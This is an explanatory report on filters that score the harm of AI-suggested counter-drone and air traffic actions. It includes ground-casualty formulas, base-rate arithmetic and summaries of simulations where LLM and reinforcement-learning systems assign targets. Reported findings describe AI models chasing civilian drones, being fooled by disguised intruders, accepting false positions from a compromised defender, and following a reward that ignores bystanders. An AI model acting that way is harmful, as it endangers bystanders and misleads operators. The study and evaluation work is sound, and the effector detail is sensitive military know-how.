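# Risk-scoring filters on AI-suggested actions in airspace and counter-drone operations: design and accountability

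## What is a risk-scoring filter, and where does it sit in the decision?

A risk-scoring filter is software that estimates the harm a suggested action could cause, then clears the action, warns about it or blocks it. At airports, military bases and public events, counter-drone software may suggest that security teams jam an intruding drone, intercept it with another drone or fire a laser at it. Air traffic control software may suggest that an aircraft turn, climb or wait to stay clear of others. Any of these actions can hurt bystanders. The filter is meant to catch dangerous suggestions before the operator, the person who sees them, acts on them.

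Makers and armed forces publish little about the filters they use in the field. Most public knowledge comes from simulations, makers' own descriptions, a few official tests and some incidents, and these sources vary considerably in reliability.

### The counter-drone chain

Manuals divide the process slightly differently. Slides from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) list four stages: detect, track or locate, classify or identify, and mitigate, which is the official word for stopping a drone or reducing the harm it can do. The military sequence in The Lightning Press' *The Kill Chain* is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Its last step, checking whether the action worked, is missing from the DHS version. For a filter, two more steps need to be listed separately: judging how dangerous the drone is, and checking whether the chosen response is safe. That makes eight steps: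 detect, track, identify, judge the threat, choose a means of stopping the drone, check that choice, act, and assess.

Detection already depends on a system's settings. HDIAC (2022), a US Defense Department information centre, defines a detection as a declaration that a drone is in the presence of a sensor, and notes that some systems also report birds and airliners, depending on their thresholds. A more sensitive setting finds more real drones but raises more false alarms. *Effective Counter-UAS*, a paper by William Oxford for the British firm Roke, which makes drone detectors, presents this trade-off as common to all sensing systems.

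Tracking turns detections into a path. Radar does this over several kilometres, day and night, but in towns its signal bounces off buildings and produces ghost targets. Separate sensors can also each report the same drone, so the operator sees several drones where there is one. An advisory committee to the US airspace regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warned about this in the *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Detection and Mitigation Systems Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), because a false swarm can prompt a heavier response than a single drone warrants.

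Identification means working out what the object is and, if possible, who is flying it. Radio receivers can pick up the control link and indicate the pilot's direction, though a drone on a pre-programmed route may give off almost no signal. Of the common sensors, only a camera can show whether the drone is carrying something, and according to Oxford, a small drone may have to come within a kilometre before a camera can confirm it.

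The threat score comes next. It is an estimate of how dangerous the detected drone is. An operator or software may assign it, and it may be only a place in a queue. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), a 2026 handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body, offers four headings for the judgement: the person flying, the platform, the process of control and the payload. Judgements about all of these except the platform are often guesses while the drone is in the air.

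Someone chooses an effector only after that. An effector is the means used against the drone, such as a jammer, a laser, a net, a gun or an interceptor drone. The filter checks the choice, and if the filter clears it, the operator acts. Someone then checks whether and where the drone has come down, and whether a second attempt is necessary.

All this has to happen very quickly. *Preparing for Hostile Drones in Urban Environments* (Townsend-Drake, 2024), a report for a network of city counter-terrorism bodies, puts the speed of a consumer drone at 40 to 70 mph, so the drone covers the last kilometre in about half a minute to a minute. JAPCC's *A Methodology for Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, suggests that armed forces may have to speed up their decisions and probably delegate them to lower levels of command. The short time is also the reason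 to automate the check on the response, because nobody can look up who is standing under the flight path and which aircraft are behind it in the seconds left.

### The parallel chain between aircraft

Air traffic control software follows much the same order. It takes in radar tracks and ADS-B, the radio signal by which an aircraft broadcasts its identity and position. It then projects each flight path forward and flags pairs of aircraft that will pass too close. Some tools then suggest a manoeuvre, which needs checking at this point because it could create a new conflict with a third aircraft or take the flight into closed airspace. The controller then gives the instruction and watches whether the tracks separate.

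A delivery drone has no pilot on board to look out of the window, so it may have to run this chain by itself. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) takes up the problem after the alert, when the only decision left is which way to go and the other aircraft's future path is uncertain. It compares rules for choosing the direction by their risk ratio:

$$R(P) = \frac{C(P)}{C(P_0)}$$

Here $C(P)$ is the number of encounters in a fixed simulated set that end in a collision or unsafe separation when the drone follows rule $P$, and $C(P_0)$ is the number when it takes no avoiding action. If 50 encounters end badly without avoiding action and 5 do under $P$, the ratio is 0.1. A manoeuvre that turns a safe pass into a collision adds to $C(P)$, so the ratio includes both the harm the response causes and the harm it fails to prevent.

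### Threat score and response-risk score

Counter-drone work has no such common unit. The danger from a hostile drone depends largely on its operator's intent and its payload, while the danger from stopping it depends on physics and on who is underneath. A response-risk score covers only the harm that the suggested response could cause.

The risk of acting against a drone needs its own score, separate from the threat the drone poses. According to *Establishing a Framework for Counter-UAS*, from the trade site C-UAS Hub, operators at a mass gathering must constantly judge whether acting against a drone would endanger the crowd more than the drone does. A drone carrying a grenade over a packed stand deserves close to the highest possible threat score, but shooting it down would drop the grenade into the stand. Shooting may still be right if the alternative is worse, but operators can't compare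 the two dangers using a single "risk" score.

Either score can also be wrong while the other is right. In February 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026), US border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a borrowed military laser at an object that turned out to be Mylar balloons, and soldiers near Fort Hancock later shot down a drone that belonged to the border agency. Both were mistakes about the target. If the sky behind the targets was empty, a filter that scores only the response could have correctly rated both shots low-risk and cleared them.

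A response-risk score that counts only falling debris and stray beams would miss the harm from disruption and crowd crushes. Townsend-Drake reports that the US National Football League has a policy of stopping the game and clearing the field when someone spots a drone, and lists stampedes and crushing among the possible consequences of a stadium attack. The task force's handbook points out that a drone meant to disrupt an event succeeds if it merely forces the authorities to close the airspace.

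### Effectors and their side effects

The handbook describes four ways to defeat a drone: breaking its control link, disrupting its navigation, attacking its software, and using kinetic means to hit or catch it. Kinetic means carry the greatest risk of collateral damage, according to the summary by Inside Unmanned Systems. A drone hit by a gun, missile or interceptor usually falls, along with its battery and whatever it was carrying, and shots that miss also come down somewhere. An October 2025 exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida showed that drones can be hard to catch with nets and are hard to hit with rifles at night.

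A jammer blocks a drone's control link with radio noise but does not damage the drone itself. Depending on its programming, the drone may then land, hover, fly home or carry on. Townsend-Drake thinks jamming is unlikely to work against drones that use mobile-phone networks, satellite links or pre-programmed navigation. The noise also reaches other receivers, and the FAA committee lists air traffic control, mobile phones, hospital equipment and emergency response systems among the things at risk. Jamming satellite navigation signals, or sending out false ones (spoofing), can also affect nearby aircraft, cars and phones that rely on those signals. Taking control of the drone's operating system and landing it avoids much of this interference and keeps the evidence intact for investigators, but it requires sophisticated tools.

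Lasers burn the drone, which then falls as it would after any other shoot-down, and the beam itself can be a hazard if it misses or passes the target. In AeroVironment's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026), an engineer at the company, which makes the LOCUST laser, says the beam narrows to a focus at a controlled distance and then spreads, falling to about a tenth of the intensity a few hundred metres beyond. An official test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in March 2026 partly checked such claims. Evaluators fired the US Army's AMP-HEL laser at a grounded Boeing 767 fuselage for up to eight seconds, and the task force reported no structural damage, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026). They fired from several distances, but the task force released only the result for the maximum effective range,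 where one would expect the least damage. Avoiding structural damage is also easier than protecting pilots' eyes, which can be injured by light far too weak to mark aluminium.

High-power microwave weapons disable electronics with a burst of radio energy. *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (2026) models the chance of damage separately for a drone's motor controllers, flight controller, satellite-navigation receiver, camera and battery management. The part that fails affects the risk on the ground, because a drone with dead motors drops, while one with a dead camera may fly on. The paper also reports that one such weapon, Epirus's Leonidas, stopped all 49 drones in a swarm during field testing, which a response-risk score would need to treat as up to 49 falling objects.

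### What goes in and what comes out

To assess a proposed response, a filter needs the effector and direction of fire; the drone's position, height, speed and weight; an estimate of how many people are underneath; the positions of nearby aircraft; and a list of off-limits places and radio frequencies. From these it computes one or more response-risk scores and compares each with a threshold, the score at which the result changes. Some conditions are hard limits, which block the action whatever the scores. A gating rule combines these checks into a clearance, a warning or a block. The operator can accept the result or override it, either by acting despite a warning or block or by refusing a recommendation that the filter has cleared.

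Many fielded checks are fixed rules with no learned component, and some involve no score. AeroVironment describes its laser's checks as votes on whether the laser is pointing away from the keep-out zones, whether it has a proper lock on the target, and whether the interlock switches are engaged. If any vote is "no", the trigger does nothing. The command system, which merges radar, aircraft transponders and other sensors into one picture of the sky, also has votes. This is the manufacturer's description, and it does not rule out a learned component somewhere, but every check listed reads as a fixed rule, and each vote is a hard limit.

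Hard limits can block actions that pose no danger. During the White Sands test, the AMP-HEL was tracking a simulated target, without firing, when it suddenly shut down. It had picked up the signal of an aircraft miles away, on its way to Albuquerque, that lay within about one degree of the line to the target. Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, told DefenseScoop that this was a tipping point in showing the FAA that the safety function works. The shutdown does show that, but it was also a false block, because the laser could not have reached the aircraft. A score that took distance into account could have let the operator carry on, but it would require more complicated software that could go wrong in more ways.

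AI may contribute to the suggestion, the score or both. Roke's system uses AI to find and classify drones in camera images, so its mistakes can carry into the suggestion. Under the task force's handbook, AI only sorts, correlates and flags sensor data, and people decide what to engage. Learned scores need more suspicion than they tend to get. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested whether a neural network's own measure of its uncertainty could expose false detections. The measure's overall result came mostly from easy errors, which already had low detection scores. Among confident detections, which are the ones somebody might act on, it ranked errors no better than the ordinary detection score did. A filter that used this measure to hold fire on uncertain targets would have gained very little among those confident detections.

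### The people around it

The developer builds the filter and chooses what it measures. An approving official or body permits its use and sets or accepts its thresholds. Commanders decide who may fire and when. Operators work within these decisions, usually with the least time and the least say over the thresholds. The airspace regulator has to protect other airspace users.

The FAA publicly approved the laser after its first shots. It observed the White Sands demonstrations after the Texas incidents had led to airspace closures. On 10 April 2026, the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon, stating that proper controls were in place and that the system posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The task force declined to give DefenseScoop the text of the agreement, so outsiders cannot see which thresholds the FAA accepted, if it accepted any.

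Somebody also has to move other traffic out of the way. FAA's *UAS Detection, Mitigation, and Response on Airports* warns that using counter-drone systems may provoke responses that disrupt air traffic. The FAA committee thought the air navigation service provider, the organisation that separates aircraft, should keep aircraft clear, but that neither counter-drone operators nor air traffic control in its current form could do this. It recommended a new entity for the airspace around airports. This gap matters for filters because they can only check an action against flights they have data on. Soldiers shot down the drone near Fort Hancock after the border agency had launched it without notifying the military task force on the border.

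### A drone over a car park

Suppose a 1.1 kg drone is flying across a car park towards a full stadium. The match has begun, so tens of thousands of people are in the stands and only a few are among the parked cars. Radar is tracking the drone, but nobody yet knows who is flying it or whether it carries anything.

Townsend-Drake expects most incidents involving unauthorised drones at stadiums to come from careless, untrained or uninformed pilots, and the one who flew a drone at the 2023 FA Cup Final was reckless rather than malicious. But in October 2022 a Spanish court sentenced a jihadist for planning a drone attack on a stadium during a major football match. A breach of the law does little to show which kind of pilot is flying. Wang, Liu and Song (2020), in *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)*, recorded that US rules ban drones within three nautical miles of a stadium from an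 hour before an important event until an hour after it, so an unauthorised drone is in breach whoever is flying it.

Now the system suggests an effector. If the drone is brought down over the car park, it would most likely hit a car or the tarmac, but the camera may not yet show from that distance whether it carries a payload. Once the drone is over the stands, the operator can see far more, but anything that falls lands on people. The safest time to act is therefore when the operator knows least about whether action is necessary, and the threat score and the response-risk score may well rise together as the drone flies in.

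## What do AI systems suggest, and which mistakes must a filter catch?

The suggestion to stop the drone over the car park could come from several kinds of software, which fail in different ways. Some programs learn by trial and error which drone to target first. Others use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to assess the scene and assign targets. Analytics tools tell a commander which sightings deserve attention but don't suggest a shot. Nearly all the public evidence about these systems comes from simulations, exercises and makers' descriptions.

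### Ranking and assigning targets

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act in a simulation many times and rewarding good results. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, used it to train a program that defends three zones with four effectors against 50 attacking drones. At each step, the program picks a target for every effector, using noisy estimates of where the drones are and how much explosive they carry. After 80 million training steps, it allowed less damage on average than a hand-written rule. Palmas intends the program's target choices as advice to an operator or other software.

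Leaving aside a scaling factor, the reward at each step is

$$r = -\sum_{j \in H} p_j \, v_{z(j)}$$

where $H$ is the set of drones that hit a zone in that step, $p_j$ is the explosive power of drone $j$, and $v_{z(j)}$ is the value of the zone it hits. Nothing else counts. A shot that misses and lands on a road costs the program nothing, and neither does a wreck that falls on one. If two shots are equally likely to succeed, training gives no preference for the one over an empty field. The program can't hold fire either, because it must name a target for every effector, and every drone in the simulation is hostile. A filter behind such a program would be adding a cost that the program never learned, and in a built-up area it would probably block a lot of suggestions.

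Language models need no special training to assign targets. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, a text description of ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three sites to defend. The description included distances, closing speeds, the time until each target would arrive, its threat level and the previous assignment. The model took one or two seconds to return a row of ten numbers, which gave each interceptor a target. In the simulation the interceptors stopped all ten targets, though the targets did not manoeuvre and conventional assignment methods did about as well.

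The software checks every reply, mostly for form. It removes stray characters, queries the model again if the reply is garbled, and switches to a conventional method after repeated failures. It also clips target numbers to the permitted range. If the model output target 12 when there were only ten, clipping would change the answer to target 10, a valid order that nothing in the scene supports. These checks are necessary, but an order can pass them and still be unsafe.

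*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a wider choice. Every few seconds, a model tells each of four defenders to hold position, scout, ram an intruder or help a teammate surround one. One of the six models tested, Qwen3-30B, failed to produce a valid answer so often that the researchers dropped it from the results. A planner with fixed rules captured more intruders than four of the other five models and let intruders through less often than three of them. The models were mostly small, and newer ones may do better, but so far their ability to take in text and pictures is a stronger reason to use language models here than the quality of their assignments.

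The US Air Force is paying for a more modest tool, software that compares drone sightings across bases. *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Air Force has extended a contract with the firm Base Operations by up to $2 million, through early 2028. The command that wants the software has asked whether each drone is "careless, clueless, or criminal". The software looks for repeated and similar flight patterns, then tells the user whether a sighting needs a closer look, and why. At present, junior officers log sightings in spreadsheets. Under one earlier arrangement, a base's detections were sent away for analysis, which took two months and produced a PowerPoint that was already out of date.

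This is the maker's description of a prototype. The tool proposes no response, so a response-risk score has nothing to check. The tool's most serious mistake would be to dismiss a sighting that mattered.

### How many suggestions would work?

Some of the best public data on AI suggestions and their mistakes come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. As described in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools. Software teams then build AI tools for the same decision, and the Air Force compares the results. The scenarios are battles between armed forces, so the numbers don't apply to counter-drone work at a stadium. But the task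 in the second round, picking the best weapon for a target, is the same step as picking an effector for a drone.

| Round | What the AI suggested | Speed | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Actions to take against a target | "Seven-fold" faster than people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Best weapon for a target | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people made 3 in about 16 minutes | About the same as people; one company's tool about 70% |
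| DASH 3, September 2025 | Full courses of action | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | Best tools 97%; people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure in the official account |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions and courses of action | No figure in the official account | No figure in the official account |

The speed figures depend on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference per plan from DASH 2 numbers that a general gave to reporters. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the same round at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. By either figure, the software makes suggestions faster than anyone can check them. Two companies'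 tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Even if 97% were workable, 6,000 solutions would include 180 unworkable ones.

The share of suggestions that are workable is harder to determine. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account of DASH 2, reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that one fix would have raised one tool's validity from 70% to over 90%. Major General Robert Claude was less positive, telling Breaking Defense that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both may be right, because software could match people and still often produce unworkable plans if people do as badly as they did in DASH 3. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the 97% in that round as the best tools' result and the 48% as the typical human result, but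 it gives no figure for the average tool.

The mistakes in DASH 2 were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told DefenseScoop that some experiments went wrong because the Air Force had not supplied weather data, though a person would have considered the weather anyway. The 97% in DASH 3 doesn't show that the tools have overcome this problem, because the simulation couldn't fully include weather in that round either, and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

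In May 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, chained tools for three decisions, so that each tool worked on the previous one's output. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, an officer said his team could do five or six tasks in the time it takes to do one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Errors build up along a chain. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the whole chain would be right only 73% of the time.

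A plan could also meet the Air Force's standard in DASH 3, "viable and tactically valid", and still be unsafe, for example by dropping debris on a road.

### When language models run the defence

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated a defence in which language models choose every task. Four defenders protect a small region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. Once a second, a model picks tasks such as chasing an intruder, guarding a station or scouting, and ordinary control software flies the defenders. A defender that reaches an intruder destroys the intruder and itself. An intruder that enters the region counts as a breach and ends the episode.

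The study compared three ways of organising the defenders. In the commander team, one model gives every defender its task. In the consensus team, each defender's model adjusts bids for the tasks and an auction assigns them. The independent defenders use the same bids without an auction. Each team played from 30 random starting configurations, with both intruder counts, under five network conditions: a perfect network, random message loss, message loss in bursts, short radio range, and one compromised defender that sends false positions. All 900 episodes used the same low-cost model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on both sides.

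Excluding episodes with false positions, intruders got past the consensus team in 15% of episodes, the independent defenders in 29% and the commander team in 32%. Most of the difference came from episodes with four intruders, and the three-point gap between the independent defenders and the commander team could easily be chance. The independent defenders kept duplicating work. On a perfect network, two or more of them had the same task in 68% of checks, while this never happened in the consensus team. The commander avoided duplication, but only 16 of the 39,077 tasks it assigned were to scout for intruders.

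Bad networks hurt the commander team most. Its breach rate rose by 10 percentage points with burst losses, 12 with false positions and 18 with short radio range, while the consensus team's changed by at most 5 points. Only the 18-point rise has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so the evidence for the other two rises is weak.

The study tested defenders' models with low and high authority to make decisions. At low authority, a model chooses among prewritten settings, which can lower an intruder's priority but can't rule out chasing it. At high authority, it sets 12 weights in the bidding formula and can cut the value of chasing an intruder to zero. The most useful result for filter design is that giving the low-cost model high authority raised the consensus team's breach rate from 15% to 53%. Once the model had data on one intruder, it put too little weight on watching for others.

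With high authority, a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did much better than the low-cost model. On a perfect network with four intruders, its team suffered breaches in 7 of 30 episodes, against 23 of 30 for the low-cost model. But the low-cost model did equally well at low authority, so in this game, restricting the weak model's choices worked as well as replacing it with a better one. That is encouraging for putting hard limits on imperfect systems.

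In a smaller simulated test, over five starting configurations, Ullah and colleagues added a bird and two civilian drones and gave the models data on everything in the air. The three teams that used the low-cost model each lost three to five of their 20 defenders in collisions with these harmless objects. Of the 12 collisions, 11 were with civilian drones. GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders this way. At high authority, it dropped birds from pursuit in all its answers about them, and civilian drones in 91%. The low-cost model dropped civilian drones in only 3%. At low authority, a correct judgement had limited effect because the models could not choose to leave an object alone.

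Acharya and colleagues found much the same with older models. Across 240 games and three models, defenders almost never pursued a bird, but Gemini 2.5 Flash alone sent defenders after civilian drones 134 times in 80 games. A bird is recognisable by its shape, but a civilian quadcopter looks much like a hostile one. Over a real stadium, the two could be the same make and colour, and a picture of the aircraft would not be enough to tell them apart.

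Disguise misled both models. When the intruders were represented by pictures of drones built from stuffed birds, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped them from pursuit in 59% to 61% of its decisions, up from between 1% and 16%. A one-sentence warning reduced this to between 0% and 25%.

The simulation is deliberately simple, and Ullah and colleagues do not claim that it represents a deployed system. Movement is two-dimensional, and there is no wind. Sensors make no errors within their field of view, and the models see reference pictures instead of footage from a moving camera. There are no people on the ground, so the results do not measure the harm from an interception. The 40-second limit probably hides some failures, since 113 of the 161 intruders remaining at the end of four-intruder episodes were closing on the region. The simulation also pauses while a model responds. The median response time was 2.0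 seconds for the low-cost model and 5.7 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol, so without the pause GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the better judgement, would act on older information.

### Why most alarms can be false

Hostile aircraft are common in these simulations. In the picture test by Acharya and colleagues, each object had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone. The share over a city is probably tiny, so a larger proportion of alarms there would be false.

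Suppose 1 detected drone in 10,000 is hostile. A classifier flags 99% of hostile drones, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which is its false-alarm rate. Among a million detected drones, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless drones. Of its 10,098 alarms, then, 99 are hostile, or about 1%. The general formula is

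$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s b}{s b + f(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of drones that are hostile (the base rate), $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. If 70% of drones were hostile, as in the simulation, 99.6% of the same classifier's alarms would be right. A developer who tested it only there would have little idea of how it would behave over a city.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Vincent notes that counts of drone incursions remain largely classified or unresolved, and the rate must vary from place to place. An unauthorised drone heading for a full stadium is more suspicious than a random drone. If 1 in 100 such drones were hostile, half the alarms would be right. That may justify a closer look, but it is a poor basis for bringing a drone down and dropping wreckage near a crowd.

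Raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% hardly helps, because it adds only one correct alarm per million drones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half the alarms correct, even if only 1 in 10,000 drones is a threat. Adding a second check with the original error rates would do about as well, provided its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Two programs analysing the same blurred image are unlikely to make independent mistakes. A radio receiver that leads security staff to the pilot might provide an independent check, since they could find that the pilot is, for example, a wedding photographer.

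### What a response-risk score can catch

A low response-risk score does not correct a false alarm. If every alarm led to a suggestion, and the response was equally risky whether the drone was hostile or harmless, about 99 in 100 responses the filter cleared would still target harmless drones.

The score therefore cannot catch most misidentifications, as the Texas laser incidents suggest. An important exception is when the supposed drone is a crewed aircraft broadcasting its position by ADS-B, because a filter can match the two positions and block the shot. Misidentification can also make the score wrong. If the software mistakes the 1.1 kg drone for a toy weighing a quarter as much, it will underestimate the danger from the wreck.

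Infeasible actions need a different check. Software may assign an interceptor that has already been launched, or suggest jamming a drone that is following a pre-programmed route. The response-risk score for such an action may well be low, because an action that never happens or has no effect is unlikely to hurt anyone. But the operator loses time, and has very little to spare in the car park case. Much of the remedy is for the system to track which effectors are ready, how far they reach and what they work against. Some infeasible actions do cause harm, though. An interceptor that can't catch its target still comes down somewhere, and a good score would include that risk.

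An ignored constraint is a condition that the suggestion should have respected but didn't. The score is most useful for catching these mistakes. It can account for the crowd that Palmas's reward leaves out, and hard limits can cover closed airspace and forbidden frequencies. But the score only catches constraints that affect harm. The infrared weapon under cloud might score well, because its problem is that it may not find its target. The filter also needs its own data. If nobody gives either program wind data, the suggestion will ignore the wind, and the score will be based on the wrong location for falling debris.

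Constraints can also change during an operation. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the July 2026 DASH scenario included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire. A filter that still used the old rules would clear some forbidden shots and block some permitted ones.

A good suggestion can become dangerous if the data behind it is out of date. Townsend-Drake gives a consumer drone's speed as 40 to 70 mph. At that speed, it would cover roughly 35 to 65 metres in the 2.0 seconds the low-cost model took, and 100 to 180 metres in the 5.7 seconds GPT-6.1 Sol took. That could take it from the car park to the stands. The filter can catch this if it recalculates the score from the latest positions just before the operator acts, and rejects tracks older than a set age. The defenders simulated by Ullah and colleagues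 had no such age limit and projected old sightings forward in a straight line.

An age limit won't catch false data. The compromised defender in that study shifted an intruder's reported position but left the time of the sighting unchanged, and the commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes. To catch a false report like this, the filter would have to compare it with another sensor's report.

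A risk-scoring filter can't help when the software fails to suggest an action, because there is nothing to score. This happens when an AI commander never sends out scouts, or when a model classifies a disguised intruder as a bird. Operators would need another safeguard, such as a display of the aircraft the software ignores, shown early enough for them to disagree.

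## How is the danger to people on the ground scored?

If the software suggests shooting down the 1.1 kg drone, the filter has to estimate how many people the wreck would kill. The usual measure is expected casualties, the average number of deaths over many repeats of the same action in the same conditions. Most of the method comes from research on drones that fail by accident, and makers of counter-drone systems publish too little to show how many of their filters use it. In its commentary on Shelley's *Ground risk model for UAVs*, C-UAS Hub considers such models relevant to counter-drone work near crowds.

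### The formula

Expected casualties are the product of five factors:

$$E = p \times \rho \times A \times u \times k$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the drone falls, $\rho$ is the number of people per square metre where it lands, and $A$ is the area struck, in square metres. Together they give the average number of people in the drone's path. The factor $u$ is the share of people whom no roof or vehicle would protect, and $k$ is the chance that a hit kills.

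The stadium example assumes that a fall is certain, the area struck is 1 m² and the chance of death is 0.1. The car park has 5,000 people per km² (0.005 per m²), and 30% of them are unsheltered. The open stands have one person per m², all unsheltered.

$$E_{\text{car park}} = 1 \times 0.005 \times 1 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.00015$$

$$E_{\text{stands}} = 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

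That is one death in about 6,700 shootdowns over the car park, and one in ten over the stands. These values are only illustrative.

*Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) and *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) use nearly the same product for accidents. The first factor in both is the chance that the drone fails, so Pang and colleagues get deaths per hour of flight. Both also add a term for traffic, because a drone that hits a moving car can cause a crash. A filter at a stadium beside a busy road would need that term too, since the simple formula treats every driver as sheltered.

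### How a few seconds change the score

A moving drone doesn't drop straight down when something disables it. Software can allow for this by dividing the ground into cells and weighting each cell by the chance that the wreck lands there:

$$E = p \sum_c q_c \, \rho_c \, A \, u_c \, k$$

where $q_c$ is the chance of landing in cell $c$.

Suppose the drone is 150 m from the stands, 50 m up and flying straight at them at 20 m/s (45 mph). Ignoring air resistance and treating the ground as flat, it would take 3.2 seconds to fall and would land 64 m ahead. Suppose the landing point varies around that distance with a standard deviation of 20 m.

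| Delay before the hit | Drone's distance from the stands | Chance the wreck lands in the stands | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 150 m | Under 0.001% | 0.00015 |
| 2 seconds | 110 m | 1.1% | 0.0012 |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 10% | 0.010 |
| 5 seconds | 50 m | 76% | 0.076 |

Delaying the shot by two seconds makes it eight times as dangerous, and delaying it by five seconds about 500 times, even though the drone is still outside the stadium. Most of the danger score comes from small chances of a very bad landing. After two seconds, the 1.1% chance of reaching the stands accounts for almost nine-tenths of the score. GPT-6.1 Sol needed 5.7 seconds to respond in simulation, which would use up all of this safety margin.

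A simpler method is to draw a circle around the drone and assume that the drone could land anywhere inside it. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which European regulators use to authorise riskier drone flights, uses such a circle to choose how finely to map the population. Dronedesk's *SORA population density calculations* gives the circle's radius as the drone's height divided by the tangent of 30°, which is 87 m for a drone 50 m up. After the two-second delay in the table, the circle would not yet reach the stands, so a filter that relied on it would miss the eightfold rise.

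Old position data have a similar effect to waiting. *Who Can Safely Wait?* (2026), a paper on sharing 5G network capacity among drones, puts an upper limit on the ground risk that, apart from a scaling factor, is

$$\rho_{\max} \, \pi \, (r_{\min} + v_{\max} h)^2$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest population density nearby, $r_{\min}$ is the initial uncertainty about the drone's position, $v_{\max}$ is its top speed and $h$ is the time since the last update. With an initial uncertainty of 10 m and a top speed of 20 m/s, two seconds without an update widen the circle from 10 m to 50 m. It then covers 25 times the area. This is a worst case, because the drone can't be everywhere in the circle, but it gives a filter a reason to raise the score as a track ages.

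The score can also fall. It would be about 0.00035 over the middle of a pitch with 25 people on it, only slightly more than twice the car park's figure. But a drone can only get there by crossing the crowd, and the formula leaves out what the drone might do on the way.

### Counting the people underneath

A census records where people live, so it is most reliable at night and of little use for estimating the crowd in a football stand. *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recommends flagging places such as stadiums and replacing their census figures with assigned values. To help countries choose these values, EASA compiled daytime estimates for built-up sports areas across the EU. The median was 770 people per km², and the highest was 40,155. Both are far too low for a stand with one person per m², which is a million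 people per km², about 1,300 times the median and 25 times the highest estimate.

Much of this error comes from averaging the estimates over squares 1 km wide, in which 50,000 spectators come to only 0.05 people per m². The data also date from 2011. For flights over sports facilities, EASA suggests checking the schedule of events, which a filter could also do.

Even a correct match-day figure is out of date once the match ends. If the crowd leaves through the car park at a density of 0.2 people per m², with nobody sheltered, the score there rises from 0.00015 to 0.02. A filter that relies on a stored map would still rate the car park as the safe place to act.

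Phone data can show crowds that a census misses. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2022) reports that earlier researchers used phone activity to find unusual gatherings around sports stadiums and steer drones away from them during emergency landings.

Oh and Yoon (2022), in *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations*, tested how much the time of day matters. They simulated a 1.1 kg drone flying 20 m above Seoul and closed the airspace wherever the risk exceeded 1 in 10 million per flight hour. In Jung, a business district, they closed 2.6% of the airspace when they counted residents and 36% when they counted the people present between 1 and 2 pm. In Mapo, a residential district, the figures were 14% and 12%.

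In the companion paper, Oh and colleagues closed only 8.9% of the airspace in Jung at the same hour. They used a flight height of 30 m, but the same failure rate, chance of death and limit. The fourfold gap probably comes from differences in how the two papers mapped people, buildings or airspace, which is a reason not to rely on one such map.

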